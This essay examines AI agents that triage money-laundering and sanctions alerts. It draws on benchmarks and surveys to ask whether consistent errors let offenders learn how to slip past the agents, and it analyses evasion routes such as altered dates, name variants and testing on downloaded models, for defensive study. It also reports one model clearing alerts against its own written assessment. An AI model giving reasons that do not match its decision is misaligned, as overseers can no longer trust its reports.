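# AI agents that triage suspicious cases, and offenders who learn how they decide

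## What does an AI triage agent do, and who tries to get past it?

The law in most countries requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, fraud and sanctions breaches, and to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime. Software does most of the monitoring, but it flags far more cases than a bank could investigate properly, so someone has to decide which alerts deserve a closer look. In this first review, called triage, the reviewer either clears the alert, closing it as harmless, or escalates it to a more senior colleague. Payment firms use much the same process for suspicious card payments, and online platforms use it for posts that may break their rules.

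Junior analysts used to do nearly all of a bank's triage. Banks now give parts of it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model looks things up in other systems, works through several steps and produces a decision or a recommendation with reasons. Institutions value an agent's ability to apply one written policy to every file at any hour. But this consistency may also help offenders. They see which of their payments go through, and a reviewer that always decides the same way may be easier to figure out than a group of analysts whose decisions vary.

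### From alert to report

In an invented case, a café's account receives nine cash deposits in two weeks, each a little under 10,000 dollars, and the owner wires most of the money abroad within a day of each deposit. US banks must report cash deposits above 10,000 dollars, and people who want to avoid a report split larger sums into deposits below that amount, which compliance staff call structuring. The café's deposits trigger a rule for this pattern in the bank's monitoring system, which adds an alert to the queue.

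A first-level analyst opens the alert and gathers what the bank knows: the account history, the turnover the owner declared when opening the account, earlier alerts, and any news coverage. The analyst then compares this with the bank's written policy. If the café has just taken over a second site and the deposits match its takings, the analyst clears the alert and writes a short note explaining why. If the wires go to a company that nobody can trace, the analyst escalates the alert to a second-level investigator, who has more time, can look at linked accounts, and can have the branch question the customer. The investigator either closes the case or recommends a suspicious activity report, which the bank files with the authorities.

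In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) identify triage as the point in anti-money laundering (AML) work where people make the most decisions, so small gains there add up. The agent they design closely follows the analyst's routine. It first retrieves a bundle of evidence: the rule that fired, the relevant transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and, where they exist, similar past cases. It leaves out superseded policies and anything the user has no right to see. The language model then chooses whether to dismiss the alert, monitor the customer further or escalate. It attaches a confidence level, suggested next steps and a rationale in which every important claim must cite an item in the bundle.

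In the last step, the system checks whether the rationale is real. It alters one plausible fact, for instance by removing a risky counterparty or narrowing the time window, and tests whether the decision and reasons change as they should. It also lists the smallest changes that would have altered the outcome, which would be very useful to both an auditor and the café owner.

Some agents handle only one part of the work. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built one that looks for bad press about a customer. It searches the web, reads the top ten results and answers three fixed questions about each document: whether it describes the customer, how negative it is, and how risky the activity it attributes to them is. It averages the answers to each question, then gives a final score between 0 and 1 with a justification.

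Banks can choose how much of an investigation to hand over to an AI agent. At FNBO, a bank in Omaha, agents research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, which the bank says halves the time required (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The banking-software firm FIS is developing an agent with Anthropic that does more. According to the vendors, it gathers the evidence, compares it with known laundering patterns and brings the riskier cases forward, while investigators make the final decision (A-Team Insight, *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*). BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first to work with it. An agent given still more of the work could clear the alert and write the file note without human review.

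### Ten thousand alerts, two hundred of them illicit

Most alerts are false positives, and this would be so even with a good monitoring rule. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 250 are laundering money. Its rules flag 200 of the 250, and wrongly flag just under 1% of the rest. That is a respectable performance, and it produces a queue of 10,000 alerts in which 9,800 are harmless. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The true proportion varies by bank and by rule, and no bank knows it exactly.)

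Accuracy is a poor guide here, because an agent that cleared the whole queue would be right 98% of the time but catch no illicit cases. It is better to compare the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a needless escalation wastes 100 dollars of an investigator's time, a miss (an illicit case that triage clears) costs 20,000 dollars in harm, penalties and later clean-up, and second-level review gets everything right.

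| Triage policy | Misses | Needless escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 200 | 0 | $4,000,000 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 9,800 | $980,000 |
| Escalate 90% of illicit and 10% of harmless alerts | 20 | 980 | $498,000 |
| Escalate 95% of illicit and 20% of harmless alerts | 10 | 1,960 | $396,000 |

The last two rows show that doubling the needless escalations to avoid ten misses saves about $100,000. At these prices, an alert is worth escalating if it has at least a 1 in 200 chance of being illicit, so a well-run triage desk will deliberately escalate many cases that turn out to be harmless.

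The 200-to-1 ratio is a guess, but a miss probably does much more harm than a needless escalation. A second reviewer corrects a needless escalation within days, but usually nobody looks again at a cleared alert, so the account stays open for the next transfer. Needless escalations still cause problems beyond the wages spent on them, because customers wait for their money and investigators get tired. The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a set of case studies from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, describes a regional bank that found the many false alerts from its old rules raised the risk of overlooking important alerts.

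The same publication reports that one global bank monitors over a billion transactions a month and filed about 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or roughly one for every 88,000 transactions. The ratio is crude because one report can cover many transactions, and suspicion isn't proof. The bank says its machine-learning system, which scores risk before analysts see a case, has cut false positives by 60% and finds two to four times as much suspicious activity. Improvements of that size explain much of automation's appeal.

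### How far banks have gone by late 2026

It is hard to say how many institutions let an agent close a case alone. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise caution about banks' claims of AI adoption because the terms are not clearly defined, and the surveys support their advice.

The most careful figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered the survey's detailed questions about agents, and that 80% of them used agents to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

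The 2% is probably not a reliable measure of how many firms have agents that clear financial-crime alerts unaided. The true share could be higher. An agent that clears a sanctions alert whenever the customer's date of birth rules out a match is acting within a predefined rule, so its owner could reasonably have counted it in the 46%. But the share is very unlikely to be anywhere near 46%, because the survey covers agents of every kind, and the most common ones write code or help with office work. No more than 9% of firms expected, even within a year, to let agents do sensitive things such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

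In June 2026 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) reported that banks were using AI in their financial crime work to summarise cases, triage alerts and draft narratives, mainly to save time. Most banks used AI somewhere in risk or compliance. Only a few described it as supporting decisions rather than speeding up workflow, and even fewer had autonomous agents in their core detection systems. The HKMA expects the near future to look similar, with agents working under supervision alongside investigators.

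Two other surveys are consistent with this, but a third is not. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, and more than half of these were still piloting them. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), which carries the branding of the vendor Hawk, surveyed 125 banks about this field in particular. Of these, 21% used agents in case investigations and 11% in monitoring transactions for money laundering. According to CIO Dive, however, a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with the British 2% unless one survey used "autonomy" much more broadly than the other. The British survey deserves more weight because its categories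 are spelled out.

Agents that assist analysts are now common, while agents that close cases alone appear to be rare. The difference matters little to an offender if an analyst approves the agent's recommendation too quickly. An analyst with sixty files to finish, each with a summary and a recommendation to clear, will probably accept most of the recommendations, and the agent has also chosen which evidence the analyst sees. Ranking has a similar effect, because a tired reviewer may spend only thirty seconds on an alert that the agent put at the bottom of a long list.

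### Cases made by people who want to pass

Language models also help to sort medical scans, a task that resembles triaging suspicious cases: the queue is long, true cases are few, and a miss does more harm than a false alarm. But tumours, unlike offenders, don't adapt to how scans are read, so a model that catches 90% of them this year should catch about 90% next year, provided the scanners and the patients stay much the same. The patient also wants the doctor to find the disease, and later tests often reveal a miss.

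The people behind illicit alerts gain from being cleared, and they can change the amount, the timing, the paperwork or the name on the account. Hong Kong's regional bank described money moving through several products and countries in patterns designed to avoid detection. The catch rate a bank measures in a test therefore reflects how offenders behaved in the past.

In the queue of 10,000, the agent in the table's third row misses 20 illicit cases. Suppose those 20 have something in common, such as a plausible invoice attached to each payment, and the offenders behind half of the other 180 illicit cases start to copy it. Misses rise from 20 to 110 and the total cost rises from about $500,000 to $2.3 million, but the agent's accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.1%. The bank's confirmed cases fall from 180 to 90, which a manager could easily mistake for good news.

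The copying is more realistic for an organiser with many accounts than for someone who launders money once. The one-time launderer gets a single answer from the screen and may never learn the reason for it, while the organiser gets an answer for each account. A digital bank in the HKMA's case studies looked for mule accounts, which people open or lend so that others can move illicit money through them, by examining the photographs that customers submit when they open accounts remotely. In one instance, more than 200 accounts seemed to belong to one syndicate because the same type of vehicle, the same furniture or the same group of phones kept appearing behind different faces.

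That bank now screens for suspicious backgrounds and reports a 30% rise in the mule accounts it detects. The system had been live for less than a year when the bank reported this, and a syndicate that noticed the screening could hide the background with a plain sheet. The bad-press agent has a similar weakness. It averages scores over ten search results, so a customer who filled the first page with bland profiles might well lower the averages behind its verdict. Chernakov and colleagues tested it on lists of academics, politicians and people under sanctions, none of whom had any reason to prepare for it.

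### What "consistent" can mean

People who praise or fear the consistency of AI agents often have different properties in mind.

The agent returns the same decision whenever it is given the same file. Language models don't do this automatically, since they usually pick their words with some randomness. Banks want this consistency because supervisors and auditors ask why an alert was closed, and an answer that changes on every run is hard to defend. Torres and colleagues point out that regulators increasingly expect a bank to be able to trace its closures as well as its escalations.

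**The same policy for everyone.** Two customers whose cases differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the branch they use or the spelling of their names, should get the same treatment. This is fairer as well as easier to defend, but a team of forty analysts with different temperaments struggles to achieve it. An agent can have the first property, treating identical files identically, and still lack this one if it is consistently harsher on customers with foreign-sounding names. A bank can also apply one policy to every customer without always treating identical files identically, for example by sending a randomly chosen one in twenty cleared alerts to a second reviewer. A bank could therefore give up some of the first property, which is the one an offender can learn from most directly, without treating anyone unfairly.

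It is still unclear how much banks have gained on either count. When Chartis Research asked banks which benefits AI had actually brought, 74% ranked faster triage and investigation in their top three, but only about a third ranked more consistent, higher-quality outcomes in their top five.

**The same model at many firms.** Firms end up sharing models without intending to, because they buy from the same few suppliers. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models and 76% used OpenAI's models. Those figures cover every use of AI, and many firms use more than one supplier, so the figures set only a loose upper limit on how many triage desks could share the same errors.

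## How often do AI triage agents err, and do their errors follow patterns?

In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, the illicit cases that the agent missed all had a plausible invoice attached, so offenders could copy them. An agent that missed the same share of illicit alerts more or less at random would have looked equally good in a test, but offenders would have had no pattern to copy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random.

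Rabanser and colleagues also take a principle from aviation and nuclear power: a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This makes sense when failures come from weather or worn parts, but it is much less reassuring when criminals are watching the system, and the study leaves out deliberate attacks. For a triage agent, then, the error rate matters, but so does any pattern in the decisions behind its errors that an outsider could learn.

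### Three models and one sanctions policy

The most useful public test concerns sanctions screening, in which a bank checks its customers against official lists of people it may not serve. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) used 7,103 entries from the UK and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these customers, 1,200 represented people on the lists. Some kept their exact names, while others had a Turkish spelling, a different word order or typing errors, and half had a date of birth slightly different from the listed one. The other 11,000 represented people not on the lists, including namesakes with a quite different date of birth and people with a surname similar to a listed one.

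Name-matching software raised 7,383 alerts on these customers. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, gave each alert to three open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers. Huyut set their temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, and gave all three the same 291-word policy. They could clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was somebody else. Under the policy, a small date discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as a conflict, and a spelling variant still counted as the same name.

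The main comparison used the 5,823 alerts from fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert if the dates conflicted and otherwise escalated it. The rule needlessly escalated 298 innocent customers because it couldn't tell a similar surname from the same surname. The models escalated between 7 and 206 innocent customers, but they missed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert.

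All three models passed a safety test that Huyut had registered before the experiment, which required showing that a model's miss rate was less than 2 percentage points above the rule's. But the rule itself missed 1.8% of the listed people, when it should have missed none, because of a bug in the program that generated the customers. No listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth, but the program had changed the day to the 18th for 21 listed people whose true day was the 28th or later, and the policy treats a difference that large as a conflict. The rule correctly cleared those of the 21 who raised alerts. The models escalated nearly all of them, which broke the policy but improved their scores.

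Without these 21 people, the rule misses nobody and no model passes, with upper confidence limits on the extra misses ranging from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Huyut published both versions of the analysis. The corrected one was done after the fact but is clearly more credible, so the table uses it for the misses. The bug did not affect the results for innocent customers.

| Screener | Innocent customers escalated (of 1,653) | Listed people missed (of 1,097) | Commonest reason for a miss |
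|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 206 | 21 | Treated a date discrepancy as a conflict (18) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 86 | 24 | Cleared the alert against its own assessment (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 17 | Treated a variant as a different name (11) |

As the last column shows, the models mostly made different kinds of errors, even though they had the same files and policy. The counts are small, but chance is very unlikely to produce a split this lopsided. DeepSeek's model missed listed people almost only when the date was slightly off, which the policy had told it to tolerate. Gemma treated names with reordered words or typing errors as different names. Qwen usually wrote, correctly, that the name was a variant and the date compatible, but cleared the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would not have seen the mistake.

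At least one of these errors, treating off-by-one dates as evidence against a match, probably extends beyond a single model. Qwen and Gemma also made it six times each, and Huyut notes that language models did the same in OpenSanctions Pairs, an earlier benchmark for matching sanctions entries.

DeepSeek's model missed about 0.2% of listed people whose dates matched the list and just under 4% of those whose dates were slightly off. A listed person who knew this and used documents with a slightly wrong date would be about twenty times as likely to slip through, but the model would still catch him more than 95% of the time. This tendency is too weak to count as a blind spot, by which I mean a kind of illicit case that an agent regularly clears. The model may clear some narrower combination nearly every time, such as one type of date error with one type of name, but twenty-one misses are too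 few to show it.

The larger gap was in the name-matching software, which runs before the models. Across all the name types, fuzzy matching raised no alert for 83 listed people, several times as many as any of the models missed. It missed 31% of the listed people whose Arabic-origin names had a Turkish spelling, and a second method, which compares numerical representations of names, still missed 26%. Like the screens banks used long before language models, this software is fully deterministic, so anyone whose spelling gets past it once will get past it every time.

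The work the models save is more likely to justify their misses when listed people are rare. Gemma spared investigators 291 needless escalations but missed 17 listed people. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $100 for a needless escalation and $20,000 for a miss, it saved about $29,000 and cost $340,000. But roughly 40% of the customers who raised alerts in this test were listed people. If the share were 2%, the same miss rate would cost only about $10,000 for the same saving, so Gemma would save more than it cost. However, a sanctions breach may well cost a bank far more than $20,000, in which case the rule looks better again.

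The test has other limits. A program generated the name variants, and real customers' errors are messier. The models were of moderate size, and Huyut ran them with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models might miss fewer people. None of the invented customers was trying to avoid detection.

### Stronger models on a harder task

Frontier models have since done much worse on full money-laundering investigations, where the evidence is spread over many transactions. Randall reports in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (2026) that the firm Bretton AI tested 14 of them on 79 first-line alerts in a benchmark called L1 AML Bench. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the alerts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra 34%, and the average across all attempts was 28%. On cases with ten or more counterparties, the average fell to 13%.

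These figures understate how well the models caught criminals. To pass, a model had to make the right decision and also write an accurate, defensible record of it. The models' decisions matched the human analysts' 65% of the time, so more than half of the attempts with the right decision failed on the reasoning or the paperwork. Those failures matter to a bank's auditor but not to a launderer, who only needs the alert to be cleared. Still, if the analysts were right, 65% is poor accuracy for deciding whether to escalate.

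The benchmark's source, Bretton AI, also has a stake in the result. Its product page, *AI agents for financial crime compliance*, offers banks agents for this work and lists "consistent policy application" among the selling points. Low scores for general-purpose models help the company sell its more specialised product. This is no reason to dismiss the benchmark, but an independent test on different cases would be very useful.

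Eight of the 14 models missed needed escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. If a miss does far more harm than a needless escalation, a triage agent should err towards escalating. The comparison depends partly on the mix of cases, since a test with many suspicious cases gives a model more chances to miss. Agents also don't always err towards missing cases. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) tested agents that search for bad press about businesses, and their false positives most often came from flagging something real but too old or too minor to matter.

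For 11 of the 14 models in Bretton's test, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than wrong data. The models often had the warning signs and still drew the wrong conclusion. I suspect such errors recur on similar cases more often than failed database lookups do, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

Better evidence helps agents avoid some errors. Torres and colleagues' evidence-retrieving agent reached an F1 score of 0.62 for escalations on synthetic laundering data. F1 combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of cases needing escalation that the agent found, so a score of 0.62 could mean 62% on both. This was the best result among the systems they compared, which included fixed rules and a language model without retrieved evidence.

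The researchers' other scores are relevant to Qwen's odd behaviour. The agent's citations were valid 98% of the time, but it scored only 0.76 out of 1 for changing its decision and reasons coherently when the researchers altered a key fact. An agent can therefore cite real evidence that didn't drive its decision, so a bank may not find its agent's habits by reading the explanations.

### Twenty-four cases that no model passed

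All 14 models in Bretton's benchmark failed the same 24 of its 79 cases (30%). The models failed 72% of cases on average. If their failures had been independent, the chance of all 14 failing a given case would have been about 1% (0.72 to the power 14), which predicts roughly one such case in the benchmark. The true prediction is slightly lower because some models were better than others.

So the failures were not independent. This may be because some cases are harder than others, rather than because the models share a blind spot. The published totals would fit if 24 cases were beyond any current model and the models failed independently on the other 55, with an average pass rate of 40% on those. The overall pass rate would then be 28%, as reported.

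The number of counterparties probably doesn't fully explain why cases were difficult. Models passed 13% of the time on cases with ten or more counterparties. If they failed independently at that rate, all 14 would fail the same case about 14% of the time. Even if all 79 cases had been that complex, only about 11 would have defeated every model. Some cases must have been harder than the 13% pass rate implies, or the models must have tended to fail together for another reason.

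The marking could explain why models fail the same cases. If the standard for the written record is demanding, every model may fail a case that most of them decided correctly. Models that decided correctly would also fail if the analysts' own answer was wrong. Shared habits are another possible explanation, and a plausible one because language models make many of the same errors in other fields.

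Bretton could separate these explanations by publishing each model's decision on each case. The most informative cases would be those that experienced analysts readily escalate but all 14 models clear. From the totals alone, there could be anywhere from 0 to 24 of these. Twenty-four would be alarming, because an offender who learned to imitate them could expect to get past any bank that uses one of the models.

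### Running the same case again

An agent's errors are also harder to exploit if they vary from one run to the next on the same case. Ahn and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Taktile, ran three agents on 47 real businesses, three times each with identical inputs. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent verdicts 83% of the time, the one using Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, and the one using GPT-5.2 Pro 71%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

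Most of the variation was in borderline cases. In one, the agent found the same settled employment lawsuit against a Kansas oilfield company on all three runs but flagged it only once. Rewording the instructions also changed the results for a different model, whose detection score ranged from 77% to 87% across three phrasings of the same request. A bank could therefore change its agent's behavior by accident when it tidies up the prompt.

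Ahn and colleagues recommend sending the cases the agent has low confidence in to a human, which in their test were about 7% of the total. This is a sensible way to improve accuracy, and it would have caught the Kansas case. But the agent would still decide the high-confidence cases without human review, and those are likely to be the ones it decides the same way every time. If it confidently cleared a case it should have flagged, no one would review the mistake unless the bank also checked a sample of cleared cases.

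Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined both the decisions agents made and how they used their tools in 2,957 runs on synthetic compliance and data tasks. In one set-up for the data tasks, the agent made the same decision in every trial on 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In some compliance cases, tool use was identical but the decision changed. A bank therefore can't infer that an agent will reach the same decision because it follows the same steps, or vice versa.

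An agent's errors can vary from run to run and still follow fixed patterns. The best example comes from outside finance. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 every time, 12 only sometimes, and 63 never. Its pass rate on a single attempt was 19%. If every task had had that same 19% chance on every run, the agent would have failed about 30 tasks all five times, less than half of the 63 it actually failed. About 78% of the variation in its scores was between tasks, and the rest was between runs of the same task.

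The amount of noise is hard to measure. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 50 of the tasks, results varied between runs for 46% of them, compared with 25% in the larger set. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary software, attributes such variation partly to ambiguous instructions and partly to randomness in the agent. If that holds for triage, a bank that writes a clearer policy will get more consistent decisions, including more consistent mistakes.

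The usual measures of consistency don't penalise an agent for getting a task wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and score the task as (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always clears forged invoices is therefore rated perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also found that, across 15 models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, even as accuracy rose.

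### Real thieves, but fixed records

None of these tests included an offender who could respond to the agent. The closest is *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on real cryptocurrency thefts. It covers 24 incidents between 2018 and 2025 and about five million transfers. The agent starts with a few known transfers and must work out where the money went, which is a task for later investigation rather than triage. With GPT-6 Astra, an average of 81% of the transfers the agent reported belonged to the case, and its queries found 85% of the relevant transfers.

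These thieves were hiding their money, so the result is some evidence that agents can cope with deliberate concealment. But they were hiding it from the investigators and software of the time, and the records don't change in response to what the agent does. The agent chooses which addresses to follow, and a wrong choice can leave a whole branch of the money trail unexamined. A thief who knew which branches the agent tended to skip could send the money there, a possibility Fu and colleagues did not test.

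A direct test would show people which of their cases an agent cleared, have them design new ones, and measure whether more got through in later rounds. It would also have to penalize failed attempts, since those would draw a human investigator's attention. At the miss rate Huyut found for slightly wrong dates, DeepSeek's model would miss about one in 27 listed people.

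## Is an AI agent easier to predict than a team of human reviewers?

A launderer who gets one payment past a team of forty analysts has learned fairly little, because a different analyst will probably review the next one. If an AI agent cleared the payment, the same agent will review the next one, so what worked once will probably work again. The agent may also stay unchanged for months, because a cautious bank retests it after every change.

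The launderer may be able to practise on a copy of the agent. The three models in Huyut's sanctions test are free to download, so the launderer could run one at home, give it a plausible policy and try out forged invoices without any bank noticing. The copy would be imperfect because the launderer wouldn't have the bank's customer data, case history or instructions, and even rewording the instructions can change an agent's results.

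Agents are also less consistent than their reputation suggests. In tests by Ahn and colleagues, they sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs. Suppliers can change the version of a model they serve, as Huyut warns, so an agent may start deciding differently without the bank planning it.

An agent can also weigh far more evidence than a fixed rule such as "flag repeated cash deposits just under $10,000", so even the bank would struggle to write down exactly which cases its agent will clear. This probably protects the bank less than it seems to, because an offender needs to find only one kind of case that the agent reliably clears.

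### How much human experts disagree

The best-known evidence on human inconsistency comes from insurance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Two of the three ran a noise audit at an insurance company, comparing the prices that different underwriters set for identical policies. In an interview reposted in Thingfinder's *So that's noise, and you find variability* (2018), Kahneman explains that the measure is the difference between the prices set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of those prices. Prices of $9,500 and $10,500, for example, differ by 10%.

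*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 senior executives gave a median guess of 10% for how much expert judgments differ. At one insurer, the median difference was 55% between underwriters, as if one had said $7,250 and the other $12,750, and 43% between claims adjusters.

Money-laundering specialists may be no better than novices at spotting suspicious cases. In *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023) asked 80 bank staff, with an average of 6.7 years' experience in the field, to judge whether each of 12 short written cases contained suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction. The researchers had adapted the cases from real ones, half of which ended in a conviction. The staff were right 50.1% of the time, while business students with no experience were right 51.2% of the time.

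The experts called 66% of the conviction cases suspicious, and also 66% of the other cases. The split on each case implies that two randomly chosen experts would disagree about 43% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if they tossed coins.

A single bank's team would probably do better than this. The participants came from 13 countries, had no common policy to apply, and couldn't look anything up. A trial is also an imperfect standard, since an acquittal doesn't prove the money was clean.

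Even so, there is a hint of the same problem in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026). A junior and a senior practitioner graded the same 28 pieces of AI reasoning about laundering against the same written criteria. On the step where the AI matches the evidence to a known laundering pattern, the junior passed 96% and the senior 68%.

### What an offender can do with the noise

One of Ogbeide and colleagues' conviction cases concerned a doctor who cashed patients' cheques worth about $8,990 on each visit to the bank. The researchers classed this as structuring, but only 51% of the experts found it suspicious. Suppose a launderer copies the doctor's method ten times, and a randomly chosen expert from this group reviews each attempt. Each attempt has a 49% chance of getting through, so the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 1,250. An agent that reliably cleared this kind of case would pass all ten.

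Noise therefore protects a bank mainly against people who need to succeed repeatedly. It also makes it harder for them to learn how reviewers decide, because a launderer whose first attempt succeeds can't tell whether the method was good or the analyst was lenient. But someone who needs to move money only once gets through by luck about half the time, which is far too often for a bank.

The calculation also assumes that a different analyst handles each attempt. In many systems, most noise comes from differences in how particular people react to particular cases, according to a passage from Kahneman and his co-authors' book quoted by Econlib. One analyst may always distrust cash businesses, while a colleague always distrusts foreign wires. Each could be quite predictable, and the team is hard to predict only because the offender doesn't know who will get the file. If the bank sends every alert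 about a customer to the same person, much of this protection disappears.

Banks also have good reasons to reduce noise among their human staff, which would make the staff easier to predict too. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman as saying that having 12 underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. Averaging 12 independent judgments cuts the noise by only about 70%, but he is right that it doesn't reduce the errors they all share. A triage desk that decided every case by committee would be more accurate than one analyst, but an offender could more easily learn what it tends to overlook.

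### Habits, bribes and leaks

Human teams also have predictable habits, and outsiders know some of them. Structuring exists because the $10,000 reporting threshold is common knowledge. Workload makes teams predictable too. Osterrieder's course notes on money-laundering controls describe analysts who have 30 to 60 minutes for each alert and hundreds in the queue, and who rubber-stamp alerts under pressure to clear the backlog. These are teaching notes rather than measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A launderer who knew that a team had a monthly quota could send payments in the last days of the month, when analysts are most rushed. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but the people who approve its recommendations still do.

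Offenders can also bribe or befriend people. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in a US money-laundering case in 2024, prosecutors described a network that had given employees gift cards so that they would keep processing its transactions. That kind of help doesn't require knowing how the bank decides, and it removes the noise from an analyst's decisions, since a bribed analyst will clear whatever he can.

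Offenders can't bribe an agent, but they may be able to bribe the employees who can read its instructions, change its settings or override its decisions. A corrupt analyst can usually help only with the files he handles, whereas an employee who sold the agent's instructions and test results would help the buyer with every file in the queue. The bank can limit this access to a few people and log what they do, which is harder with forty analysts who all need to open cases.

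A bad habit is probably also easier to correct in an agent than in a team of human reviewers. A bank that discovers its agent accepts invoices too readily can change the instructions and test them on old cases within days. Retraining forty people takes longer, and some of them will return to the old habit. But the bank has to notice the problem first, which may take a long time because few people recheck cleared alerts.

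A single AI agent is probably easier to predict than a human team for an outsider who makes many attempts, because he learns about the same decision-maker from each result. The human team is easier to predict for someone with a friend on the triage desk.

### One model at ten banks

Human analysts differ from one another, both within a bank and between banks, but AI agents may not. Researchers call it monoculture when many institutions rely on the same model and therefore share its errors.

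Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can do harm even when the model is better than what it replaced. In their main example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that both can buy. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter would rank the candidates independently, and might put first a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

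Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each do better by choosing the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together hire weaker candidates than if both had used their less accurate recruiters. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which this happens. The algorithm must be more accurate than the recruiters, but not by too much, because a perfect ranking would do no harm however many firms shared it.

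The harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a bound on the losses in another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither model includes applicants who study the algorithm to fool it.

Triage also differs from hiring because two banks can both reject the same launderer. But as in hiring, a second opinion adds little if it comes from the same source as the first. Suppose a payment passes through the sender's bank and the recipient's bank, and each misses 10% of illicit payments. If their errors are independent, 1% of illicit payments get past both, but if the banks share a model that makes the same errors at each, 10% do.

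Buying from different suppliers may not fully solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, against about 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second set, they did so 60% of the time, against 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

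Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't fit triage perfectly, because the only wrong answer for an illicit alert is to clear it. A bank therefore needs to know how often two models get the same case wrong. The 24 cases that all 14 models failed in Bretton's benchmark are more relevant, although the models might have failed them only because they were difficult.

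Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is more directly useful. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then imagined 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But applying to all 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

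*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the correlation is built into the measure. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias.

In Huyut's results, by contrast, the three models missed listed people for mostly different reasons. Using different models therefore probably still helps, but a group of banks shouldn't rely on it as much as the number of suppliers suggests.

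Suppose ten banks like the one in the earlier example each have 200 illicit alerts and an agent with a blind spot that makes it miss 20 of them. If offenders learn about the blind spot, half of those behind the other 180 cases at each bank exploit it, adding 90 misses costing $20,000 each. One group of offenders per bank is looking for the blind spot, and each group has a 10% chance of finding it. Any group that succeeds sells the method to everyone else.

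| | Ten different blind spots | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Misses before any discovery | 200 | 200 |
| Extra misses once offenders know a blind spot | 90 | 900 |
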